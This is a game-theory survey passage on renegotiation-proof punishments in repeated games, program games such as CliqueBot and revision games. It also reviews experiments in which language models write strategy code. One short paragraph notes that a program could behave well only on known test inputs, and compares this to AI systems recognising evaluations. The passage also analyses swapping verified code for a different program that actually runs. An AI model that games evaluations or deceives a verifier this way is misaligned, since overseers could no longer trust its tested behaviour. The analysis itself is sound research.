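
Farrell and Maskin generalize the argument to any two-player game in which each player has finitely many moves. They ask which average payoffs sufficiently patient players can reach in a WRP equilibrium.

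Write a for a pair of actions, one for each player, either of which may be random. Let gᵢ(a) be player i's payoff from it, and let cᵢ(a) be player i's cheating payoff, meaning the most player i could get in that round by responding as well as possible to the other player's part of a. Scale the payoffs so that each player's minimax payoff is 0, and take any feasible pair of average payoffs v = (v₁, v₂) with both numbers above 0. Farrell and Maskin's Theorem 1 states that v is the outcome of a WRP equilibrium for all d close enough to 1 if there are action pairs a¹ and a² such that

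c₁(a¹) < v₁ and g₂(a¹) ≥ v₂,

c₂(a²) < v₂ and g₁(a²) ≥ v₁.

The players use the pair a¹ to punish player 1. During the punishment, player 1 must get less than the agreement normally gives, even by cheating, and player 2 must get at least as much as it normally gives her. The pair a² does the same with the roles reversed. These conditions are also almost necessary. If v is a WRP outcome at any discount factor, such pairs must exist, except that cᵢ(aⁱ) may equal vᵢ.

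In the prisoner's dilemma, a¹ is the payback round, where player 1 cooperates and player 2 defects. Player 2 gets 3 from this round, and player 1 could get at most 0 by cheating in it. The same pair works for every agreement that gives both players more than 0, so all of them are WRP when the players are patient enough.

To prove that the conditions are sufficient, Farrell and Maskin have the players play a¹ for a fixed number of rounds after player 1 cheats, then return to normal play. If player 1 cheats during the punishment, it starts again. The punishment has to be long enough to outweigh the gain from cheating, but short enough that player 1 would rather finish it than keep restarting it. With patient players, such a length exists. As the punishment runs down, player 1's continuation payoff rises towards v₁, while player 2's falls towards v₂ or stays level, so at no point would both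 gain by skipping ahead.

The converse argument starts from the continuation that is worst for player 1. Player 2 must get at least v₂ in it, since otherwise both players would prefer to go back to the start of the agreement. Player 1 must also be unable to gain by cheating in its first round. Since no worse continuation could follow, player 1 would cheat if the payoff from cheating were higher than what this continuation offers. Farrell and Maskin show that the actions in that first round meet the conditions for a¹.

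In *A Note on "Renegotiation in Repeated Games"*, Günther (2017) finds and corrects a mistake in the published proof's treatment of normal play. Sometimes no single pair of actions yields v, so the players have to achieve it as an average over time, without ever reaching a point where both would prefer a different stage of the plan. Farrell and Maskin built this average partly from rounds in which the players randomize independently, and assumed that this could produce a payoff the proof needed. Günther gives a game with two moves per player where independent randomization cannot produce that payoff, although the players could produce it by both acting on the same coin toss. His corrected proof builds the average from different action pairs and sometimes changes the punishment too, but it leaves the theorem's sufficient conditions unchanged.

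### Where renegotiation costs something

The conditions become restrictive in games where a player cannot keep the other's payoff low without giving up much of her own. Farrell and Maskin's first example is a Cournot duopoly, in which two firms choose how much to produce and the price is 2 minus the total quantity. Production costs nothing. Together the firms can earn at most 1, by producing 1 unit between them.

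To punish firm 1, firm 2 produces a large quantity x while firm 1 produces nothing. Firm 2 then earns x(2 − x). If firm 1 cheats by producing, it can earn at most (2 − x)²/4. Increasing x reduces what firm 1 could earn by cheating, but once x is above 1 it also reduces firm 2's own profit.

Suppose the firms agree to share the full profit of 1, with v₁ going to firm 1 and 1 − v₁ to firm 2. Firm 2 must produce enough to bring (2 − x)²/4 down to v₁. Its profit is then 4√v₁ − 4v₁, which must be at least 1 − v₁. This requires √v₁ to be at least 1/3, so v₁ must be at least 1/9. At that limit, firm 2 produces 4/3 and earns 8/9, the same as its share under the agreement. Farrell and Maskin show that the limit is excluded, so each firm needs more than 1/9 of the collusive profit. If renegotiation were impossible, patient firms could sustain any split that gave both something.

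When firms set prices (Bertrand duopoly), the limit is much higher because firm 2 has to punish with random prices. Farrell and Maskin calculate that if firm 2 holds firm 1 to a profit of π, firm 2 can earn at most π(1 − ln π). Holding firm 1 to 0.1, for example, leaves firm 2 with at most about 0.33, so firm 2 would not willingly carry out that punishment if the agreement normally gave it 0.9. An efficient agreement is WRP only if each firm gets more than about 0.318 of the profit.

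In a third game, two firms each choose a high, low or dirty advertising campaign. If one firm chooses high and the other low, the high advertiser earns 3 and the other 0. Two high campaigns earn 1 each. A dirty campaign against a high one earns 2 and costs the high advertiser 2, and every other combination earns both firms nothing. The firms earn the most together, 3 per round, by taking turns to advertise high against low. To punish firm 1, firm 2 runs a dirty campaign while firm 1 advertises high. Firm 2 earns only 2 from this, and no other effective punishment would earn it more. An agreement therefore cannot give either firm more than 2 of the 3.

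The table shows the share of the joint payoff each player must get in an agreement that wastes nothing, when both players are very patient.

| Game | WRP | SRP |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | anything above 0 | anything above 0 |
| Cournot duopoly | more than 1/9 | more than 1/4 |
| Bertrand duopoly | more than about 0.318 | no SRP equilibrium exists |
| Advertising | about 1/3 or more | about 1/3 or more |

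The limit is stricter for Cournot duopoly because SRP rules out wasteful punishments there. The punisher has to produce exactly 1 unit, which keeps total profit at 1 but would let the other firm earn 1/4 by cheating.

Renegotiation can also destroy cooperation. In Farrell and Maskin's modified stone-scissors-paper, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, but both get 0 if they tie. In the only one-shot equilibrium, each player picks at random and gets 1/3 on average. They could get about 1/2 each by taking turns winning.

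To punish player 1, player 2 would have to win more often than player 1 could with a best response, which is impossible. If player 2 plays her most frequent move with probability p, player 1 can win with probability p by choosing the move that beats it, and player 2 cannot win more often than that. Player 1 therefore gets at least as much as player 2 in any WRP equilibrium. The same argument applies with the players swapped, so their payoffs must be equal. This also holds in every continuation. If two continuations had different equal payoffs, such as 0.4 each and 0.5 each, both players would prefer the higher one, which WRP rules out. All continuations are therefore worth the same, so the players cannot threaten a cheater with a worse one and can get only 1/3 each.

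Evans and Maskin (1989) prove in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games* that almost every two-player game with finitely many moves has an efficient weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP) equilibrium when the players are patient enough. Stone-scissors-paper is a rare exception, and slightly changing its payoffs is enough to give it such an equilibrium.

### Fines

If the players can pay each other, the punisher's reward no longer has to come from the game itself. *Renegotiation-Proof Relational Contracts* (Goldlücke and Kranz, 2013) describes cartels that required a member who broke the agreement to compensate a competitor by buying its goods or handing over a valuable customer. The competitor gains from this, whereas a price war would hurt every member.

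A cheater may refuse to pay a fine, so a fine needs a backup punishment that doesn't depend on the cheater's cooperation. That punishment must also survive renegotiation.

*Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments* (Baliga and Evans, 2000) shows that a strongly renegotiation-proof (SRP) equilibrium always exists if players can pay each other and are patient enough, even in games that have no such equilibrium without payments. In each round, the players choose an action and a payment at the same time, and each has a fresh supply of money that is large compared with the game's payoffs. As the discount factor d approaches 1, the SRP payoffs approach the full range of efficient payoffs that give both players more than their minimax payoff.

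In Baliga and Evans's punishment, the deviator pays a moderate fine and then hands over nearly all of the gains from cooperation in every later round. The players do not go back to the old terms, as they would after payback. After the fine, the punisher gets at least as much as she could in any WRP equilibrium, so no alternative can tempt her. One round of a harsh action and a fine, followed by normal play, would not survive renegotiation. A single round hardly affects a patient player's average, so the players would expect almost the same as under normal play, minus a little waste, and some nearby efficient agreement would be better for both. Only an enormous fine could prevent this, and the players have limited money.

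Baliga and Evans consider the objection that a deviator might reject such lopsided terms as unfair. They reply that the terms are not clearly unfair to someone who broke a voluntary agreement, and that refusing them would leave the deviator worse off anyway.

In Goldlücke and Kranz's model, players can make payments at the start of each round and then choose their actions. A player who has cheated pays a fine at the start of the next round, and cooperation continues immediately. Only a refusal to pay leads to a harmful action, which lasts one round and is followed by a smaller payment.

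Whether this punishment is renegotiation-proof depends on when the players can talk. If they can renegotiate only before payments, it is, because the plan at that point is always to pay the fine and follow it with the best available cooperation, and no other plan could make both players better off. If they can also talk after a refusal to pay, just before the harmful action, both may want to cancel that action.

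In the prisoner's dilemma where cooperating against a defector brings −3, players who can use fines and renegotiate only before payments can cooperate from d = 1/3. If they can also renegotiate before they act, the threshold rises to d = 1/2. When player 1 refuses to pay, both are due to defect for one round, after which player 1 can be made to pay so much that player 2 receives the whole value of later cooperation, 4 per round. At the start of the round of defection, this plan is worth 4d to player 2, so she will insist on it only if 4d is at least the 2 she would get by forgiving. The threshold of 1/2 is still lower than the 0.6 that one round of payback requires in this game.

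Goldlücke and Kranz also find a case in which burning money helps players cooperate. In another prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is worth 1 to each player, and their simple scheme of fines makes cooperation WRP only when d is at least 1/3. At d = 0.3 the players can still cooperate if each burns 5/12 of a unit in every round. Burning money makes ordinary cooperation less attractive, so the punisher is less eager to return to it. Goldlücke and Kranz take this to suggest that the best WRP equilibria may not always look plausible when players are impatient. This oddity disappears when d is at least 1/2.

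### Protecting the agreement itself

Payback and fines work by changing what the punisher earns. Some economists instead change what happens when someone tries to renegotiate, and keep punishments that hurt both players.

Punishments can survive renegotiation under the social norms that DeMarzo and Asheim assume, which any player can invoke to restore the original agreement. In DeMarzo's version, as Farrell and Maskin describe it, a new deal holds only if everyone involved gains from it now and would also gain at every later point. DeMarzo calls the result a strong sequential equilibrium. In every game, patient players can use one to reach any efficient outcome that gives each of them more than their minimax payoff.

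Both approaches work only if the norm still binds two people who have just agreed to ignore it. That probably depends on whether anything outside the relationship, such as a community or an institution, upholds the original terms.

*From self-enforcing agreements to self-sustaining norms* (Safronov and Strulovici, 2017) makes proposing a change part of the game. A norm prescribes how players should respond to each other's actions and to proposals to change the rules, so it can punish a player who suggests forgiveness and reward one who rejects the suggestion.

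An example of this (not their own) uses the earlier punishment of one round of mutual defection, which at d = 0.9 is worth 1.8 to each player, against 2 for skipping it. It adds a rule that if one player suggests skipping the punishment and the other refuses, the proposer must cooperate in the next round while the other defects, and then both cooperate. The other player would refuse, because refusing brings 2.1 and accepting brings 2. The proposer would then get 1.7 instead of the 1.8 from staying silent, so neither player suggests skipping the punishment, even though both would prefer to skip it.

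A rule like this can protect a bad arrangement just as well as it can protect a useful threat. Safronov and Strulovici find that inefficient norms can persist even when every action is public, the players interact often and they can credibly commit to new rules. In a later version, *Contestable Norms* (2018), they report that the possible inefficiency depends on how much the players' interests conflict.

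The rules for making and answering proposals can also narrow the outcome. *Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (Safronov, 2025) describes a renegotiation procedure that leads to essentially one outcome in a class of two-player games. In that outcome, each player's payoff is proportional to what that player would gain by deviating from cooperation.

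## When a program's punishment clause is open to renegotiation

Payback and fines survive renegotiation because the punisher gains from them. A punishment clause in a program can survive simply because the computer carries it out before anyone can call it off. Whether this happens depends on when the players can change their code.

Suppose two players agree to submit CliqueBot, which cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. Player 1 does so, but player 2 submits a program that always defects. Keeping the agreement would have given player 2 a payoff of 2. The table shows what player 2 gets instead, where d is the discount factor.

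| When players can change their code | Player 2's payoff from breaking the agreement | What happens to the punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Never, once they have submitted it | 0 | It runs |
| Between rounds | 2d | It runs, and cooperation resumes in the next round |
| After reading each other's code, but before the final versions are read and run | 2 on the original terms, otherwise anything from 0 to 8/3 | Both players gain by dropping it |
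| After the other program has read it | 3 | It never starts |

No published work sets out these cases together. The arithmetic is original but applies published definitions and theorems, and the last row depends on a theorem by Duclaux and colleagues.

### Code that nobody can change

In Tennenholtz's program game, player 1's CliqueBot reads the defecting program and defects against it in the same run, and the game then ends. Both players get 0 and would rather have had 2, but they have no time to talk between the offence and the punishment.

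Player 1 could forgive only in advance, by submitting a more lenient program. This is much less attractive than forgiving after the offence, as a punisher in a repeated game can, because leniency chosen in advance still affects what the other player will do. If player 1 submits a program that cooperates with everyone, player 2 can defect and get 3, leaving player 1 with −1.

Locking the code makes the most difference when the punishment hurts the punisher, as it can in Farrell and Maskin's Cournot duopoly. Suppose firm 1 agrees to produce 0.05 units and firm 2 to produce 0.95. At a price of 1, they earn 0.05 and 0.95. Firms that choose quantities anew each period and can renegotiate cannot sustain this split, because each needs more than 1/9 of the profit.

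Two programs can sustain the agreed quantities in a single play. Both firms submit code that produces those quantities if the two programs match, and 2 units if they do not. If firm 1 submits anything else, firm 2's program produces 2 units and firm 1 cannot make a profit. Firm 2 earns nothing either, and would cut its output if it could, but its program is already running. Tennenholtz's theorem covers games with finitely many actions, so strictly it applies only if the firms choose from a finite list of quantities, such as multiples of 0.05.

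### Code that players can rewrite between rounds

Now suppose the players meet and submit new programs in every round, but cannot change them until the round is over. They are then repeating the program game itself, and a pair of CliqueBots is one of its Nash equilibria. As Farrell and Maskin point out, repeating a one-shot equilibrium forever is always weakly renegotiation-proof (WRP). So submitting CliqueBot in every round, whatever has happened before, is WRP.

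It is also strongly renegotiation-proof (SRP). No outcome of the prisoner's dilemma gives both players more than 2, so no other equilibrium can be better for both. This holds at every discount factor. Farrell and Maskin make a similar observation about repeating one-shot equilibria, but only for players so impatient that they can sustain nothing else. The result for two CliqueBots doesn't need that restriction, because their payoffs are already efficient.

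The players can forgive every offence immediately without encouraging more offences. If player 2 submits a defecting program for one round and then goes back to CliqueBot, player 2 gets 0 in that round and 2 in every later round, averaging 2d. If players chose actions directly instead of submitting programs, a forgiven cheater would average 3 − d.

| Discount factor d | Keeping the agreement | Defecting once by choosing an action, then forgiven | Defecting once against CliqueBot, then forgiven |
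|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 2.1 | 1.8 |

CliqueBots therefore need no punishment in later rounds to cooperate with each other. They can cooperate even when d is below 1/3, where no ordinary strategy can sustain constant cooperation.

The same reasoning applies to every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem makes available in a single play. Repeating such an outcome forever is WRP at every discount factor, and also SRP if the outcome is efficient. This includes games where renegotiation would otherwise prevent any cooperation. In Farrell and Maskin's version of stone-scissors-paper, for example, players who choose their moves directly and can renegotiate get only 1/3 each.

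With programs, the players can get 1/2 each. Both submit the same code. If the two programs match, the code plays stone for player 1 and picks scissors or paper at random for player 2, so each player wins half the time and they never tie. If the programs do not match, the code picks one of the three moves at random, which holds the other player to 1/3. Neither player gains by deviating, and no outcome gives both more than 1/2, so repeating this is SRP. It does not require the players to threaten each other with a worse future, which they still cannot do.

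Since CliqueBot punishes even harmless edits, players who rewrite their code between rounds may want a program that tolerates them. Cooper and colleagues discuss one that Caspar Oesterheld introduced in 2019. It cooperates with a small probability, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its choice. Two such programs always cooperate, even if their texts differ. If that probability is 0.05, a program that always defects gets 0.05 × 3 = 0.15 on average against it, so the pair is also an equilibrium the players can repeat.

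Players could also repeat a bad equilibrium, such as submitting defecting programs in every round. This is WRP too, but not SRP, because repeating CliqueBot is better for both players. Duclaux and colleagues simulated a process that might determine whether players reach a good or bad equilibrium. They randomly matched eight programs, including DupocBot but not CliqueBot, in a population where programs with above-average payoffs became more common. The population ended up cooperating fully from every random starting mix they tried. With a library of ten programs, 97.5% of the populations did. Nobody negotiates in this model, so joint rewriting may not always be necessary to escape mutual defection.

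The analysis so far treats each round as a single step. When CliqueBot meets a defecting program, both players would gain by skipping the punishment. The WRP test does not detect this because it compares only the players' expected payoffs at the start of each round.

### Code that players can rewrite before it runs

A revision window gives the players a chance to renegotiate. They submit their programs, read them, and can then change them before the computer runs the final versions. Each program still reads the other's final code. If one player has submitted CliqueBot and the other a program that defects, both will want to switch to two CliqueBots before the programs run. The threat of mutual defection therefore fails here, as it does under grim trigger.

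But player 2 gains less from forgiveness than a cheater in a repeated game does. That cheater has already received 3 by the time the players talk. Farrell and Maskin describe the past as "sunk", and no later agreement to resume cooperation takes that gain back, so a forgiven cheater ends up with 1 − d more than an honest player. In a revision window, neither program has run, so player 2 has not received anything yet. If the players return to the original terms, player 2 gets 2, the same as without the deviation.

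A player then neither gains nor loses by deviating, which is just enough for a Nash equilibrium. A small risk that the talks will fail strengthens the deterrent. If there is a 5% chance that the players run out of time and their programs run unchanged, player 2 can expect only 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 by deviating.

Player 2 gains if the new terms are better than the old ones. Suppose player 2 proposes a pair of programs in which player 1's program always cooperates and player 2's defects with probability p. Player 1 then gets 2 − 3p and player 2 gets 2 + p.

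| Probability p that player 2's program defects | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 1/3 | 1 | 7/3 |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 5/2 |
| 2/3 | 0 | 8/3 |

Player 1 gets 0 if the players fail to agree, so player 2 cannot ask for more than 8/3. Player 1 loses three units for every unit that player 2 gains.

How much of this player 2 can get depends on the bargaining. A player who can make a final take-it-or-leave-it offer can claim almost 8/3 and leave the other with almost nothing. If player 2 makes the final offer with probability q, and player 1 otherwise, player 2 can expect about 8q/3 from deviating, which is more than 2 only if q is above 3/4. A common alternative is the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the outcome with the largest product of the two players' gains. Here the product is (2 − 3p)(2 + p), which is largest when p = 0, so the players return to 2 each.

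Player 1 can also refuse to bargain. If player 1 keeps CliqueBot and player 2 can still edit, player 2 does best to go back to CliqueBot, which gives player 2 a payoff of 2 instead of 0. Player 2's demand for 8/3 is credible only if something prevents player 2 from backing down.

The prisoner's dilemma is a favourable example because the agreement started out equal. A revision window is much more damaging in the duopoly where firm 1 gets 0.05 and firm 2 gets 0.95. Firm 1 can submit a program that breaks the agreement, knowing that both firms will earn nothing if the programs run. The firms then have to bargain again, and if they split the profit equally, firm 1 gets 0.5, ten times its original share. An agreement is safe in a revision window only if each player gets at least as much from it as from breaking it and bargaining again.

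The players can also agree in advance on a penalty for reopening the agreement. Suppose they agree that, if player 2 breaks it, player 2 will switch to a program that always cooperates and player 1 to one that defects with probability 0.1. Player 1 then gets 2.1 and player 2 gets 1.7. These are the same payoffs as at the start of one round of payback when d = 0.9, and the plan is renegotiation-proof for the same reason.

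These new programs need a punishment clause in case one player submits something else at the last moment. That clause can safely threaten mutual defection, because nobody can change the code once the window closes. A revision window therefore weakens threats against breaking the agreement in a draft, but not threats against breaking it in the final version.

### Code that can change after the other program has read it

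The final version is no safer than a draft if a player can secretly replace it. Suppose player 1's CliqueBot reads a copy of CliqueBot and cooperates, but player 2 then runs a program that defects. Player 2 gets 3 and player 1 gets −1. Player 1's punishment clause worked as written, but it checked a program that player 2 didn't run. Player 1 can do the same to player 2, and if both do it, both get 0.

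Duclaux and colleagues prove a general result about situations like this. A player has undetectable deviations if the player can always replace a program with one that takes any desired action and that the other player's program can't distinguish from the original. If both players have undetectable deviations, the pure-strategy equilibria of the program game produce exactly the same outcomes as the pure-strategy Nash equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such outcome is mutual defection.

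In the proof, player 1's program stays fixed while player 2 switches to an indistinguishable program with a different action. Player 1's program receives the same information as before, so it takes the same action. Player 2 can therefore change their own action without changing player 1's, just as in the original game. In equilibrium, player 2 must already be taking the best action available against player 1's, and the same holds for player 1.

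Their model covers what programs can observe, not when players can edit them, but it is easy to adapt. In the adapted version, each player chooses two pieces of code, one to show and one to run. Players can pair any shown code with any running code, so they can always change what runs without changing what the other program reads.

Secret editing by one player is enough to end cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. If only player 2 can edit secretly, the same proof shows that player 2 must defect in any pure-strategy equilibrium. Player 1 then does better by using a program that always defects than by cooperating and getting −1.

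The punishment never begins here, so renegotiation is not what defeats the clause. Renegotiation matters again if the players meet repeatedly and discover the swap after each round. By then player 2 has already taken the 3, so the players are back in the ordinary repeated game. They need patience and a punishment, such as payback, that the punisher will not want to call off.

CliqueBot can work even when swaps are possible. Suppose that, with probability s, player 1's program reads the code that player 2 really runs, and otherwise reads the code that player 2 wants it to see. Switching to a defecting program then gives player 2 an average payoff of 3(1 − s), which is no more than 2 if s is at least 1/3. The calculation is the same as for grim trigger, with the chance of being caught in time replacing the discount factor.

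Duclaux and colleagues find a similar threshold when programs have only partial information about each other. In their experiments, a program cooperates if it assigns at least a minimum probability to its opponent being one it would cooperate with. When that minimum was 0.5, full cooperation became an equilibrium once the programs' information removed 14% of the uncertainty about the opponent. When it was 0.8, the figure was 48%, and programs that required certainty needed full transparency. These figures are for signals based on how programs behave. They also rest on an assumption about two matches whose outcomes depend on an open problem in logic. Under the opposite assumption, the programs still cooperate at high transparency, but there is no single threshold.

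Testing a program before dealing with it cannot fully replace reading the code that runs. Duclaux and colleagues point out that a player who knows the test inputs can submit a program that behaves well on those inputs and differently on all others. Tests deter this only if the program cannot tell them apart from the real interaction. Duclaux and colleagues compare this problem to the concern that AI systems may recognise when someone is evaluating them.

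### Experiments with rewritten programs

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiment comes closest to testing what happens when players can rewrite their code between rounds. The language model Kimi-K2 wrote the programs for both sides, revising each side's program after reading the other's previous one. In each of ten rounds, it wrote a plan in ordinary language and turned the plan into Python, and the program then played a ten-period match. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program received 3 points per period for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner ran each pairing ten times.

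Each program also received its opponent's current code when it ran, so it could detect and punish a defecting program in the same match, as CliqueBot does.

The models usually responded to each other's code when writing new programs. A second language model, GPT-4o, judged that only 9.9% of the strategies from the second round on showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program. But Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found that the programs themselves used the opponent's source code most in the first round, and that this use then fell sharply. In the prisoner's dilemma, the programs also became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat.

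Giving up code-reading changes which deviations the models can deter. If both programs cooperate throughout, each gets 30 points. A program that always defects against tit for tat gets only 14, but one that cooperates for nine periods and defects in the tenth gets 9 × 3 + 5 = 32, because the match ends before tit for tat can respond. A program that read its opponent's code could detect the planned last-period defection and defect from the start. Without code-reading, the models went back to punishing players who had already taken their gains.

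The experiment does not test renegotiation. The models could not talk to each other or agree to change both programs together, and the computer ran each new pair of programs without giving the models a chance to reconsider. In the prisoner's dilemma, the instructions also gave the number of rounds, so the models knew which round was last.

In a smaller experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner asked DeepSeek-V3 to write programs that cooperate with similar code, without requiring an exact match. Two copies of the model wrote their programs separately, and each pair played 20 periods. Over ten runs, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a period of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases. The instructions also suggested tit for tat as a fallback, so it is unclear how much of this cooperation came from comparing code.

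More recent experiments leave out joint rewriting too. In *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model repeatedly improve one player's program while the other player's code stayed fixed. The method worked well in several coordination games and in a task where agents gather food together, but players in such games have little reason to punish each other. *RevengeBench* (2026) includes a contest in which a language model revises its program over five rounds against an opponent that never changes. Depending on the version, the model gets the opponent's real code, a reconstruction of it or no code.

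In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) replaced code with short strategies in ordinary language. One player decides whether to share a sum of money or keep it all, and can first read how the other would decide in the same position. A language model works out what each strategy implies. In a tournament of nine strategies, sharing only with those who would share in return did best, and always keeping the money came last.

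The runner-up in Glass's tournament refused to share with selfish players or with anyone who was generous to selfish players. This resembles the social norms that punish players for offering forgiveness. But nobody could revise a strategy after reading the others, so the tournament does not show whether such a rule would stop two players from renegotiating.

Language models did make joint agreements in *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tested six models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma. Without any help, the models always defected when they played only once. In one variant, they could sign contracts that made payments depend on their actions. In another, they could let a mediator act for them, knowing in advance what it would do. Both produced more cooperation than repeating the game or showing players each other's past behaviour. But the models made their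 agreements before playing, and the contract or mediator then applied the terms automatically.

A direct test would let two models read each other's submitted programs, talk, and rewrite both programs before the programs run. Comparing this with a version that has no revision window would show whether the models forgive a defecting program and whether they submit defecting programs more often when they expect forgiveness. It would also show whether a model that breaks an agreement gets the original terms back or bargains for better ones.

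## Rewriting code up to a deadline

Players may be able to edit their programs many times before a fixed deadline, when the computer runs the final versions. Economists have studied the same situation for ordinary actions, where players prepare their moves, watch each other's preparations and revise their own, and only the final moves count. Whether the players can cooperate depends on what limits their changes.

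### Revising at random moments

In *Revision Games*, Kamada and Kandori (2020) assume that chances to revise arrive at random, at a constant average rate. At each chance, both players simultaneously choose new actions, having seen all the actions prepared so far. The last actions they prepare determine their payoffs at the deadline. Applications include orders that traders place before a stock exchange opens and positions that candidates announce during an election campaign.

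The players meet only once, but each may see the other preparing to defect and punish it before the deadline. *Cooperation in Revision Games and Some Applications* (Kamada and Kandori 2019) illustrates this with a story that has no deadline. Two samurai guard a village that bandits will attack once. Each night until the attack, the bandits come with probability p. Every night each samurai either shows up at the gate or hides, and each can see what the other does. If the bandits come, the payoffs are those of the prisoner's dilemma above.

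A later night matters only if the bandits have not attacked before it, so 1 − p, the chance that they don't attack on a given night, acts as a discount factor. Samurai who are otherwise perfectly patient can therefore cooperate by grim trigger when 1 − p is at least 1/3, which holds even if the chance of an attack is 60% every night.

With a deadline, the threat weakens as time runs out, because another chance to revise becomes less likely. Players can then cooperate only if the temptation to cheat shrinks too. Kamada and Kandori's example is an exchange of goods, given here with one parameter set to 1. Each player gives the other an amount a, which raises the receiver's payoff by a and lowers the giver's payoff by a². If both give 0.5, each gains 0.25 overall, the most they can get by giving equal amounts. In a single play neither would give anything, since a player who gives nothing loses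 nothing and still receives the other's gift.

Measure time in average waits between chances to revise, and let x(t) be the amount the players should prepare if a chance comes with t left. If anyone prepares a different amount, both give nothing at every later chance. A player has no reason to cheat if

x(t)² × e^(−t) ≤ ∫₀ᵗ [x(s) − x(s)²] × e^(−s) ds.

The left side is what the player saves by cheating, multiplied by the probability that no further chance to rewrite comes. The right side is the cooperation the player expects to lose. The best plan makes the two sides equal whenever cooperation is less than full, which gives x(t) = 0.5 until one average wait remains before the deadline and x(t) = t/2 after that.

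| Time left, in average waits | Amount to prepare | Cost saved by giving nothing | Chance that no further revision comes | Expected gain from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 37% | 0.092 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 61% | 0.038 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 90% | 0.002 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The players start with gifts of 0.5 and exchange those if no chance to rewrite comes during a final period as long as the average wait between chances. Otherwise they exchange whatever they prepared at the last chance. Each can expect about 0.184, or 74% of the payoff from full cooperation. A chapter of Kamada's *Essays in Revision Games* (2012), written with Kandori, proves that more frequent chances do not raise this figure if the game is long enough. With more frequent chances, the players start reducing their gifts closer to the deadline.

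Cooperation is possible in this example because the giver of a very small gift gives up very little compared with the gift's value. Kamada and Kandori's general condition is that the temptation to cheat vanishes fast enough, relative to the benefit of cooperating, as the players approach the outcome of a single play. Two competing shops meet this condition if their products differ, but not if the products are identical, because even a tiny price cut then wins all the customers. In an infinitely repeated game, patient shops could collude in both cases.

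The prisoner's dilemma fails the condition. Suppose two players have prepared to cooperate, and a chance to revise comes with time t left, measured in average waits between chances. A player who switches to defection gains 1 if no other chance comes, and loses 2 if one does and both then defect. Switching is therefore better when e^(−t) is above 2/3, which is true in the last 0.41 of an average wait. Since both players will defect at any chance in that period, defecting then no longer punishes anything done earlier. By the same calculation, defection is also better in the 0.41 before that, and so on back to the start.

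Kamada proves this for every game with finitely many actions in which each player has an action that is strictly best whatever the other does. The result holds whether the players revise together or separately. Randomizing does not help either. If player 1 cooperates with probability a and player 2 with probability b, player 1's payoff is 3b − a, so even the smallest amount of cooperation lowers a player's own payoff by a third of what it adds to the other's. By Kamada and Kandori's theorem, no trigger strategy can then sustain any cooperation, even if both players can see the probabilities.

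Slow reactions are another obstacle to cooperation. Kamada shows that if players need some minimum time to respond to a change, and each has a strictly best action, cooperation unravels even when they can vary their actions continuously. People who have to read and rewrite code by hand would face this problem.

### Renegotiating before the deadline

The punishment in these revision games is grim trigger, which as usual is open to renegotiation. Suppose player 1 cheats in the exchange game when the time left before the deadline is half the average wait for a revision. Each player can then expect 0.038 from later revisions if they return to the plan, and nothing if both stop giving. Both would rather forgive, so player 1 would go unpunished.

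Hao, Shi and colleagues (2021) describe a milder punishment in *Cooperation, Retaliation and Forgiveness in Revision Games*. After a deviation, both players defect for a fixed fraction of the remaining time and then go back to cooperating. According to the paper, no earlier strategy for revision games forgives. In simulations of a prisoner's dilemma with continuous actions and of a Cournot duopoly, limited retaliation coped better with errors than grim trigger. Very close to the deadline, though, the paper's conditions for equilibrium hold only approximately.

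Limited retaliation still hurts both players while it lasts, so both would prefer to skip it. Hao and colleagues do not consider whether players would renegotiate, and no published work seems to test revision games for renegotiation-proofness.

Payback passes that test in the exchange game. This derivation is original but uses Kamada and Kandori's model. Suppose player 1 cheats. At the next chance to revise, player 1 must prepare the planned amount while player 2 prepares nothing. At the chance after that, both return to the plan. If player 1 refuses to give, the punishment is due again at the following chance. Player 2 will not agree to skip it, because she receives as much as she would under the plan without having to give anything.

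The punishment takes one gift away from player 1. This affects the final outcome only if exactly one more chance comes, because with none the punishment never starts, and with two or more a later revision replaces it. The expected loss is therefore e^(−t) × ∫₀ᵗ x(s) ds, and cheating does not pay if

x(t)² ≤ ∫₀ᵗ x(s) ds.

With x(t) = t/2, both sides equal t²/4, so payback supports the same plan as grim trigger, and the players lose nothing by being able to renegotiate. Player 1 also has no reason to refuse the punishment, because refusing saves the same amount and brings the same expected loss. The calculation depends on a player saving the same amount by not giving, whatever the other player gives. One round of payback matches grim trigger in the repeated prisoner's dilemma under a similar condition.

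*Strategy revision opportunities and collusion* (Embrey, Mengel and Peeters, 2018) examines how people revise strategies in a repeated game without a fixed deadline. In the experiment, 288 students programmed simple rules for responding to a rival firm's last move. Some could not change their rule during a game, some could change it alone, and others needed the rival's consent. All could override their rule for a small fee. The students never saw each other's rules and could not talk.

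When the game resembled competition in quantities, about 35% to 37% of participants began later games by colluding, whether their rules were fixed, could be changed by consent or could be changed alone. When it resembled competition in prices, 20% did so with fixed rules, 15% when changes needed consent and 44% when participants could change their rules alone. Embrey and colleagues note that, according to the theory of renegotiation, revision should not increase collusion. They suggest that people feared ending up with incompatible rules, and that being able to change a rule alone reduced this risk. The experiment provides little evidence about joint rewriting, because participants who needed consent changed their rules after fewer than 1% of rounds.

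### Changes that become more expensive

In Caruana and Einav's *A Theory of Endogenous Commitment* (2008), each player announces an action and can change it at frequent intervals until a deadline. Making the first announcement and keeping it are free. Changing it costs almost nothing at the beginning, but the cost rises steadily until no change could be worth it. Each player's payoff depends on the final actions, minus the total cost of that player's changes.

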